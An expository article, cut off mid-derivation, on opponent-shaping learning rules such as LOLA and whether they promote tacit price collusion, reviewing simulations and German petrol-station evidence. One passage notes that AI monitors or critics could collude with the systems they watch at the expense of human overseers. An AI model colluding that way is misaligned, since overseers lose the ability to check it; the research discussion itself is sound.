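# Opponent-Shaping Learners and Collusion Between AI Agents

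## Learning agents, collusion and the comparison to be made

Opponent shaping is a family of machine-learning techniques in which an agent chooses its behaviour or its learning steps to steer how another agent learns. Researchers have studied it mainly as a way for self-interested agents to reach cooperation. Sellers have used software to set prices for years. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. If pricing software learns, and takes account of how a competitor's software will learn in response, then a technique meant to produce cooperation might also produce high prices. Judging whether it does requires some game theory, some mathematics of learning, and a clear idea of what the anticipating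 software is competing against.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so the players can all do well or all do badly. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

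The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration. In the version that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

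When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base a move on what happened in the previous round. Each also discounts a payoff that comes one round later by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Tit-for-tat is a simple strategy for this game that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, constant cooperation earns −1 a round, or −1/(1−γ) in total. Constant defection earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, or −2γ/(1−γ) in total. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when γ is ½ or more. Because tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move, the only other plan to check is alternating between defection and cooperation, and constant cooperation is at least as good as that under the same condition. With the γ of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues chose, constant cooperation earns −25 in total and constant defection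 earns −48.

Two tit-for-tat players need neither a contract nor goodwill to be in equilibrium. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), by Robert Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton, used mathematical analysis and a computer tournament to argue that such reciprocity can start among non-cooperators and persist once established. Axelrod later wrote in *How to Promote Cooperation* that this requires a long enough "shadow of the future".

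But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. The folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of payoffs in a repeated game, from mutual punishment up to full cooperation. Equilibrium theory doesn't determine which of these payoffs the players will reach. That depends a good deal on how they learn, so changing the learning rule could have a large effect.

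### The naive learner

A learning agent starts with a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and adjusts it with experience rather than solving the game in advance. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the policy of a player who remembers only the previous round consists of five numbers, the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one setting of those numbers. In more complex environments, the policy is usually a neural network with far more parameters.

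Write θ¹ and θ² for the two agents' parameters and V¹(θ¹, θ²) for the total discounted return that agent 1 can expect. The gradient of V¹ with respect to θ¹ lists how much that return would change if each of agent 1's parameters moved slightly. A naive learner takes a small step in the direction of improvement,

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta \, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

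where δ is the step size, and then repeats. Where the agent cannot calculate the gradient exactly, a policy-gradient method estimates it from sampled play, in effect making actions more probable when better-than-usual returns followed them. The naive part is the treatment of θ². The formula holds it constant, while in fact the other agent is revising it all the time.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in fifty runs. The average payoff at the end was −1.98 a round, which is effectively mutual defection. A plausible reason is that a randomly initialised opponent does not, on average, reward cooperation or punish defection, so early in training an agent gains a point by defecting and loses nothing later. Both policies drift towards defection, and neither agent meets an opponent against which cooperation would have earned a higher payoff.

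### From prisoners to sellers

Pricing has the same structure. In the textbook model of price competition, which goes back to Bertrand in 1883, sellers of identical goods set prices simultaneously and the cheapest takes the whole market. Competition then drives price down to cost. Calvano and colleagues used a gentler version in which products differ and a seller who charges more loses some buyers but not all of them. Seller *i*'s share of the potential buyers is

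$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}},$$

where *p* is price, *a* is product quality, *a*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products are. Profit is the margin over cost multiplied by this share.

Their baseline has two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1 and a quality of 2, with *a*₀ at 0 and μ at ¼. Solving the model with those numbers gives a one-shot Nash equilibrium price of about 1.47. This is the competitive price, and anything above it is supracompetitive. The price that maximises the two sellers' joint profit, the monopoly price, is about 1.92. If the sellers could choose only between these two, their profits per period would be:

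| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

The pricing game is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation. A seller free to pick any price would undercut a rival charging 1.92 by charging about 1.66, and would earn 0.41 for one period. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the rival responds. Under a strategy called grim trigger, the rival answers any price cut by returning to the competitive price for good. Calvano and colleagues put the discount factor needed for this threat to sustain monopoly pricing at about 0.4. They gave their own agents a discount factor of 0.95, so the agents were patient enough to sustain monopoly pricing this way.

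To express how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly, they use a normalised profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here π̄ is the average profit per seller once learning has settled, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is the profit at the monopoly price. The index Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In the market above, an average profit of 0.28 gives a Δ of about 0.5.

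The index measures profit, which flattens out near the monopoly price, so two sellers whose price is exactly halfway between 1.47 and 1.92 already score about 0.7. Simulations also tend to restrict agents to a grid of prices, and the competitive price may fall between two grid points. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence of collusion. In Calvano and colleagues' set-up, rounding the competitive price up to the next available price yields a Δ of about 12 percent without any collusion.

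### Explicit and tacit collusion

In competition law, how sellers arrived at a high price usually matters more than the price itself. Explicit collusion is based on an agreement, which software may simply carry out. *AI and collusion* (2026), a note from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to implement the deal. Competitors can also pass information through a shared pricing provider, an arrangement lawyers call hub-and-spoke.

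Tacit collusion is sustained pricing above the competitive level without communication or agreement. Each seller pursues its own profit, recognising that its rivals will react. Collusion between different firms' learning agents takes this form when the agents have never exchanged a message, and this is where the law is weakest. The main UK prohibition requires an agreement or a "concerted practice" between businesses, and the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) warns that collusion by self-learning algorithms may fall outside existing rules of this kind. However, the CMA can also open a market investigation and remedy coordination without proving that the firms had any common understanding.

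Economists disagree about whether high prices alone count as collusion. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, apply the term to supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without anyone having programmed them to. Calvano and colleagues also require a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it unprofitable for either seller to cut its price. They reason that prices that are high because the software optimises badly should fall once a firm installs something better, whereas prices that rest on a credible threat will persist. This is a good reason, but the requirement builds one mechanism into the definition, and an agent that steers its rival's learning might keep prices high in another way. For comparing learning rules, it seems better to define tacit collusion by the outcome and investigate the mechanism separately.

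### When cooperation is the problem

Machine-learning researchers generally count it a success when two agents escape mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Two sellers who raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.92 have done the same thing. But unlike the prisoners' payoff table, which includes everyone affected, the sellers' table leaves out the buyers. On the standard measure of consumer surplus for this demand model, the price increase costs buyers about 0.39 per period and earns the two sellers about 0.23 in total, a net loss of about 0.16.

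Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, build this point into a taxonomy of how groups of AI agents fail. They classify failures by whether the people affected want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives overlap. When cooperation is wanted and the agents share a goal, the failure is miscoordination, as when two self-driving cars follow incompatible rules for giving way to an ambulance. When cooperation is wanted but the agents' objectives differ, the failure is conflict, which they define broadly to include any outcome that leaves possible mutual gains unrealised, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. Their main example is markets, but another comes from AI safety. Several proposals for controlling advanced systems use one AI to criticise or monitor another,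 and these may fail if the two work together at the expense of their human overseers.

Whether opponent shaping counts as cooperation or collusion therefore depends on the setting and on who is harmed, and the learning algorithm can be the same in both cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, acknowledges in its course material *Back-fire Risks* that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion, and lists opponent shaping among the capabilities that can serve either. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on opponent shaping as a way to reduce conflict, and discuss price-fixing algorithms a few pages later.

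Learning agents make the older legal categories of collusion harder to apply. It is hard to ascribe an intention to collude to a simple trading program, and the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for agents that communicate in ways unlike ours.

### More likely than what?

The question is whether agents that anticipate a rival's learning reach supracompetitive prices more often, or reach higher ones, than agents that do not. The answer will depend on which non-anticipating agents they are compared with.

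Naive gradient learners provide a low-price baseline. If two of them each adjust a single posted price, they can settle only where neither gains from a small change, which in the market described above is the competitive price. If opponent-shaping learners sustained a higher price, that would be evidence that anticipating a rival's learning raises prices.

Q-learners are a tougher comparison. A Q-learning agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation and mostly picks the price that looks best. It treats its rivals as part of the environment and has no model of how they learn, yet Calvano and colleagues found that pairs of Q-learners settle on prices well above the competitive level. So an anticipating agent might collude readily and still be no worse than the software it replaced.

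A fixed pricing rule, such as "match the cheapest competitor", never updates, so a rival has no learning to shape. It can still soften competition, because a seller who knows its rival will match every price cut has little reason to make one.

A fair test also has to hold other things equal. An agent can punish a price cut only if its own price can depend on past prices, so an experiment that gave a memory only to the anticipating agents would attribute the effect of memory to anticipation. A difference in patience would cause the same problem. One anticipating seller facing a simpler rival is also a different case from a market in which every seller anticipates, not least because the sellers may divide the gains very unequally.

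"Anticipation" can mean predicting a rival's action or predicting its learning update. Suppose a rival's software retrains every Sunday on the past week's sales. On Tuesday, a seller might predict that the rival's current rule will answer a price cut with a cut of its own on Wednesday. This predicts an action and takes the rival's policy as given, which is all the opposing player needs to do under tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The seller might instead predict what rule the rival will use next week, after retraining on data that the seller's own prices helped generate. Anticipating this learning update gives the seller a new option, which is to give up some profit this week so that the rival learns to price higher from next week on.

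An agent can predict a rival's learning update without trying to shape it. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and Lesser, whose agents predict the rival's updated policy and choose the best response to it. Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), also accounts for how the agent's current choice affects that update. They consider this crucial for tit-for-tat to emerge. If they are right, the comparison should also include an agent that predicts its rival's learning without trying to influence it, to show whether prediction alone affects prices.

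## What pricing algorithms do without anticipating updates

Most evidence on algorithmic collusion concerns software that does not predict how a rival learns. Some of this software still ends up charging close to the monopoly price, and some reliably ends up at the competitive price.

### Q-learning in a simulated market

A Q-learning agent stores its estimates of long-run value in a table, with one cell for every combination of a situation and a price. Suppose the agent charges price *a* in situation *s*, earns a profit π and finds itself in situation *s′*. It then updates that one cell:

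$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. The last term adds future profit to the estimate, so a price cut that earns a lot today but leads to a situation with poor prospects ends up with a low estimate. The rival enters the formula only through the profit π and the next situation *s′*.

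In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, the situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period. Each agent chose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level, so its table had 225 situations and 3,375 cells. To fill the table, an agent has to try prices that look bad. The agents therefore priced at random with a probability that started at 100 percent and decayed exponentially. In the main experiment, it was 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million. A session ended once both agents' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

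The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. The average profit gain Δ, which is 0 percent under competition and 100 percent under perfect collusion, was between 70 and 90 percent across all of them, and 85 percent in the main experiment. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. When one of two sellers had costs a quarter of the other's, the gain fell only to 71 percent, although economists usually expect such asymmetry to make collusion much harder.

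To test whether prices were high only because the agents had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues calculated each agent's best response to the strategy its rival had settled on. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, both agents were playing a best response, and on average an agent lost only 0.2 percent of its payoff by not playing one. The researchers also removed the conditions that collusion requires in theory. Agents with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival, had a profit gain little above the 12 percent that rounding alone can produce. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35, so that agents value future profits too little for punishment to deter them, cut the profit gain to 16 percent.

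Their best-known test measures how agents respond to a price cut. They let a pair of agents settle, then forced one to charge, for a single period, the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. Both agents then went back to their learned strategies. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, and the deviating agent priced just above that. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The deviating agent typically lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and the price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

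Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as learned punishment, which other researchers challenged in October 2026. One detail supports the punishment interpretation. After a small forced price cut, both agents went on to charge less than the deviating agent had just charged. If they were only drifting back to their earlier prices, they would not be expected to move further away first.

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found that Q-learners can also collude when sellers take turns setting prices. The learners reached collusive equilibria when only a few prices were available. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in asymmetric price cycles, still above the competitive level.

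### Time, unfamiliar rivals and tuning

With mid-range settings, the agents of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about 97 years at one price change an hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on time scales that are irrelevant to the firm using it. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising long before the agents settle, and that a firm can train its software in simulation before using it.

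Training in simulation helps less than one might expect, because agents face different opponents in the market. When Calvano and colleagues paired agents that had learned to collude with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. Each original pair had evidently learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but to a somewhat lower profit gain than the original pairs had reached.

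Results also depend on the algorithms' settings, and in most of these experiments one researcher configures both sellers, whereas real competitors configure their own software. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) modelled the choice of settings as a game between two designers. Each designer picked a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten options each, and the researchers simulated all one million pairings for 40,000 rounds. They counted profits from the first round, so profits lost while exploring were included. The game had a single equilibrium, in which prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive pricing required settings that the designers would not have chosen independently.

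This is only one simple market, in which the cheapest seller takes every customer. Still, it suggests that the 85 percent figure describes Q-learners set up to learn patiently, and that selfish tuning could lead to a much lower one. Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning for pricing.

### Faster learners

Calvano and colleagues guessed that more advanced algorithms would collude sooner. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested this in the same market with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that uses two neural networks. One network, the critic, estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The other, the actor, sets prices and shifts towards those the critic rates highly. Q-learning updates one cell of its table at a time, but updating a network's estimate for a price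 of 1.80 also changes its estimates for 1.79 and 1.81.

Soft actor-critic converged in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly pricing, but the resulting prices were much less profitable. The profit gain averaged about 30 percent over 100 runs, with individual runs between 10 and 60 percent. Frick estimates that two sellers choosing prices at random would have a higher profit gain, of 40 percent.

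Frick also repeated the forced price cut. It was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases, and in most of the others the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. The 36 percent figure is uncertain evidence of collusion, because it had been 41 percent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and there was little collusion to protect. The agents' responses are better evidence. In the runs where the cut was unprofitable, the rival cut its own price for one period, and then the two agents raised prices together in small steps.

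Frick reports in passing that proximal policy optimisation, a popular refinement of the basic policy-gradient method, reached profit gains above 80 percent in around 5,000 periods, or about seven months of hourly pricing. It did so even though, like a naive learner, it has no model of how its rival learns. The agents charged high prices whatever their rival did and never punished undercutting. A competitor with better software could undercut them freely, so the high prices might not last. But the result shows that naive gradient learners are not guaranteed to price competitively, at least on the time scales a firm cares about.

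### High prices without punishment

Agents can also arrive at high prices because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen to Q-learners. In their model, the sellers' value estimates all start at zero. The sellers experiment until a deadline and then always charge the price with the highest estimated value.

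Suppose both sellers happen to draw the monopoly price in every period before the deadline. In the market from the previous section, the estimate for repeating that price rises towards 0.337/(1 − 0.95), or about 6.7. The estimates for all lower prices stay at zero because neither seller has tried them. Once experimentation stops, both sellers charge the monopoly price forever, so they never correct the zeros.

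The proof gives a positive lower bound on the probability of this happening. With two sellers and 15 prices, the bound cannot exceed one in 50,000, because it counts only this single lucky path. Chica and colleagues point out that the same argument works for the competitive price, so which price gets locked in depends on chance during exploration. The mechanism also fits the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues poorly, because random exploration alone visited each cell about 20 times there. It better describes software that explores briefly and then stops.

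*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies even simpler agents. A bandit algorithm records the average payoff from each of its actions but doesn't track its situation, its rivals or past prices. In the study, pairs of bandits play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a high and a low price. If both use the same deterministic algorithm, they make the same choice in every round, so neither ever undercuts the other. Each records payoffs only from rounds when both prices are high or both are low, and the high price therefore has the better average.

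Douglas and colleagues proved that pairs of deterministic bandits always end up at the high price. Pairs that keep choosing at random a fixed fraction of the time never do in the long run, and pairs that gradually stop choosing at random sometimes do. Calvano and colleagues almost eliminated collusion in their experiments by removing the agents' memory, but a lack of memory doesn't guarantee competition, because these bandits can collude without remembering prices.

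### Learners that stay competitive

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) looked for algorithms that reliably compete. They began with two standard methods. Multiplicative weights assigns a weight to each price, raises the weights of prices that would have done well in the last period, and picks a price with probability proportional to its weight. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds up what each price would have earned so far, adds random noise to the totals, and picks the price with the highest result. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, with 15 prices and a million periods, both methods converged to the competitive price. Q-learners had not done so in that market, and neither had the language-model sellers in other researchers' experiments.

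Both methods minimise external regret, which is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Nisan and Zerah proved that this property isn't enough to ensure the competitive outcome, since agents can minimise external regret and still settle on arbitrarily high prices.

The construction has two sellers with no costs and buyers who always buy from one of them, so the competitive price is 2. Both sellers charge 3 in about 97 percent of periods and 100 in the other 3 percent, always at the same time, and each earns about 2.9 per period. Neither could have earned more by charging a single price throughout, so neither has any external regret. Undercutting the usual price of 3 would have earned at most about 1.6, because the seller would give up the high profits from the periods when both charge 100. Undercutting the price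 of 100 would have earned about 2.75, because the seller would have no customers the rest of the time. Yet both sellers charge well above the competitive price. The market is artificial, but it refutes the general claim.

A fairly weak condition does rule out collusion. Call a price empirically dominated if some other price would have earned strictly more in almost every period so far. A domination-avoiding learner almost never charges such a price in the long run. Formally, for any tolerance ε there is a δ such that the learner eventually spends at most a fraction ε of its time on prices that another price has beaten in all but a fraction δ of periods. Nisan and Zerah proved that two such learners in a symmetric market of this type will spend almost all their time within two grid steps of the competitive price. On the grid used by Calvano and colleagues, this means they almost always charge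 no more than about 1.55.

The argument eliminates prices in rounds. In the market with a competitive price of 1.47, for example, the highest price on the grid is 1.97, and the best response to it is about 1.68. The best responses to lower prices are lower still, so 1.68 is more profitable than any higher price no matter what the rival charges, and both agents learn not to charge more than that. The best response to the highest remaining price is then about 1.56, so the agents stop charging more than 1.56 too. The next round lowers the highest remaining price to about 1.51, and the process continues towards 1.47. A similar argument eliminates prices that are too low.

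Many familiar algorithms satisfy the condition, including multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader. So does any algorithm that minimises internal regret, a stricter standard that also measures, for example, how much more an agent would have earned by charging 1.70 every time it charged 1.90. An algorithm that satisfies the condition still does so if it runs a separate copy of itself for each recent combination of prices, so memory alone doesn't make these learners collude.

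According to Nisan and Zerah, Q-learning differs from domination-avoiding learning in its foresight. A Q-learner can decline a profitable price cut because it takes into account the price war that would follow, whereas a domination-avoiding learner has to take any gain that has been available in nearly every period. Foresight explains the Q-learners well but not the deterministic bandits of Douglas and colleagues, which have none. Those bandits fail the condition because they keep charging a dominated price without ever learning that it is dominated.

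The theorem describes only long-run behavior and gives no bound on how long sellers take to reach it. It also requires every seller to use a domination-avoiding learner, so it guarantees nothing for a seller that faces a cleverer opponent.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from outside simulations comes from German petrol stations, which have to disclose their prices. Pricing software that used machine learning became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to margins in their paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Two of the same researchers describe the study's design in a summary, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

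Nobody publishes a list of stations that use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. They looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017, when the software arrived.

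Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters help pay for new technology. This method is sensible, but it would give misleading results if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

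Assad and colleagues estimate that adopting pricing algorithms raised gas stations' margins by roughly 15 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely forecast demand better, it should have helped local monopolists as well. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had. A working-paper version gives smaller estimates, 9 percent overall and 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted, but the pattern is the same.

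Clark and Ershov add that in markets where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm, stations became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a competitor did. Their response to price increases did not change. This pattern fits learned punishment and a simple price-matching rule equally well.

The researchers do not know what software the stations used, so the study cannot show which algorithm was responsible or whether it anticipated its rivals' learning. They also do not know whether competing stations used the same product. If so, a common supplier could have coordinated prices without any tacit collusion between independent learners. The study still makes it harder to dismiss the simulations as a curiosity.

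### What an anticipating learner has to beat

In Calvano and colleagues' market, any lasting price above about 1.55 would be evidence that anticipation promotes collusion if sellers would otherwise use multiplicative weights. But patiently trained Q-learners already reach a profit gain of 85 percent without anticipation, so anticipation could add little if sellers would otherwise use them.

Anticipating updates could make more of a difference where Q-learners do badly, such as when the learning period is short, the market has several sellers or the opponent is unfamiliar. The unfamiliar opponent is probably the most important case for agents from different firms, because they will not have trained together. In that case, an anticipating learner would have to beat the Q-learners' profit gain, which is about 20 percent at first and rises as they adapt to each other.

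## How LOLA and Stackelberg learning use a rival's next update

A naive learner calculates how its return would change if it adjusted its policy while its rival's policy stayed fixed. A LOLA agent instead assumes that its rival will take one learning step, and a Stackelberg leader assumes that its rival will keep learning until it can no longer improve its own return. LOLA and Stackelberg learning each add one term to the naive update, and that term causes most of their successes and problems.

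### Deriving the LOLA update

Foerster and colleagues begin with the rival. If agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, its next learning step will be

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Agent 1 then maximises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), which is its return after the rival has taken this step. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion around the current parameters approximates this return by

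$$V^1+(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\Delta\theta^2.$$

The second part is the rival's movement multiplied by how much that movement matters to agent 1. To find its own best direction, agent 1 differentiates the whole expression with respect to θ¹. Both factors in the second part depend on θ¹, so the product rule produces three terms in total:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+(\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

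The first term is the naive gradient. The second adjusts it for the rival's policy after its next learning step, treating that step as fixed. The third is the shaping term. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), which announced the method, explains this term with two agents, Alice and Bob. The term multiplies the effect of a change in Bob's policy on Alice's return by the effect of Alice's policy on Bob's learning step. The product measures how far Alice can raise her own return by changing what Bob learns.

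Foerster and colleagues dropped the second term, because they wanted the method to concentrate on shaping, and left its effect to future work. With a step size of δ, their rule is

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) put the second term back. They also point out that keeping this term and deleting the shaping term yields Zhang and Lesser's method, which they name LookAhead. A learner using LookAhead predicts a rival's update without trying to influence it.

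The shaping term is zero in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Agent 2 loses one point by cooperating whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1 cannot change agent 2's gradient, and a LOLA agent learns exactly as a naive learner would. In repeated play, an agent 1 that remembers the previous round can cooperate more often after agent 2 has cooperated and less often after agent 2 has defected. Either change makes cooperation more profitable for agent 2, so agent 2's next update moves towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. The shaping term therefore pushes agent 1 towards something like tit-for-tat when the naive gradient alone would still favour defection.

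### What the agent has to know

To compute the rule exactly, agent 1 needs the rival's current parameters θ², payoff function V², learning rule and learning rate η. In their simplest experiments, Foerster and colleagues gave their agents all four.

When LOLA agents cannot calculate the derivatives, they can estimate them from sampled play, much as an ordinary policy-gradient learner does. But the shaping term contains a second derivative, and sampled estimates of second derivatives are noisy. The experiments used batches of 4,000 sampled episodes, and OpenAI acknowledged that the method needs a lot of memory and computation. When agent 1 cannot see its rival's parameters, it can use opponent modelling, fitting a policy that makes the rival's observed moves as probable as possible and treating that policy as θ². Agent 1 still has to assume the rival's payoffs, learning rule and learning rate.

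*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: it assumes knowledge of the rival's learning rule, its derivatives are noisy, and it considers only immediate effects on the rival's updates. For competing firms, the first is probably the most serious. A seller can see a competitor's prices but rarely knows its costs, and has no reason to know how large a step the competitor's software takes when it retrains. Later methods avoid this problem by learning from experience how a rival's learning responds, without access to the rival's parameters.

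### LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA pairs in the same fifty-run experiment as their naive pairs, in separate versions with exact and sampled derivatives. They recorded how often the agents played tit-for-tat and their average payoff per round, which is −1 if both always cooperate and −2 if both always defect.

| Pair of learners | Derivatives | Tit-for-tat | Average payoff |
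|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The average payoffs are a more reliable measure than the tit-for-tat figures. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, as their tit-for-tat figure might suggest, naive pairs would have averaged about −1.8 instead of −1.98. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, and the difference between the two averages covers nearly the whole distance from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports a similar difference in a replication with the same payoff matrix, where LOLA pairs averaged −1.04 and naive pairs −1.98.

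Predicting a rival's next update without trying to influence it does not produce this result. Letcher and colleagues repeated the experiment with several learning rules, averaging losses over 300 runs, and found that LookAhead agents mostly defected, as naive learners did. LookAhead agents predict the same learning step that LOLA agents do, so the cooperation must come from LOLA's shaping term, which accounts for the agent's influence on that step. This suggests that software that only forecasts how a competitor's pricing will change is less of a collusion concern than software that accounts for its own effect on those changes.

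Foerster and colleagues also paired a LOLA agent with a naive one. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive agent −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, who averaged −1.99 in this set of runs, but the LOLA agent gained more. A player scores higher with LOLA against either kind of rival, getting −1.28 instead of −1.99 against a naive learner and −1.04 instead of −1.54 against a LOLA agent. If firms faced the same payoffs, they would have reason to adopt a shaping algorithm without outside pressure.

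Foerster and colleagues then checked whether this would start an arms race. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its rival is itself a LOLA agent. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, it averaged −1.17, worse than the −1.04 a second ordinary LOLA agent would have earned. They tested only gradient-based rules and expected that other methods might exploit LOLA.

Results were weaker in a more complex game with less information. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Any coin earns one point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent two points. Each agent's policy was a neural network. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. That share fell to about 60 percent when LOLA agents used opponent modelling instead of direct access to the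 rival's parameters. A share of 50 percent would mean no cooperation.

### The Stackelberg gradient

LOLA accounts for only one of its rival's learning steps, but a rival that learns every day will take many. Stackelberg learning makes the opposite simplification and assumes that the rival responds fully. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower then picks its best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the choice that is best for it given how the follower will respond, and the follower responds that way.

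Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, turned this into a learning rule. Write r(θ¹) for the follower's best response. The leader's return is V¹(θ¹, r(θ¹)), and by the chain rule its derivative is

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{T}\,\frac{dr}{d\theta^1}.$$

The difficulty is that r seldom has a formula. The implicit function theorem makes it possible to find the slope of r without one. At a best response the follower has nothing to gain from a small change, so its gradient ∇V² with respect to θ² is zero. If the leader changes θ¹ slightly and the follower responds, the gradient has to be zero again at the new point. Differentiating this condition gives

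$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2+\nabla^2_{\theta^2}V^2\,\frac{dr}{d\theta^1}=0,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta^1}=-\left(\nabla^2_{\theta^2}V^2\right)^{-1}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The cross-derivative on the right measures how much the leader's change disturbs the follower's gradient. The inverse matrix converts this disturbance into the distance the follower must move to restore its gradient to zero. A follower whose payoff falls off steeply around its best response moves only a little, while one with a flat payoff moves a long way. Substituting the slope into the leader's derivative gives the Stackelberg gradient:

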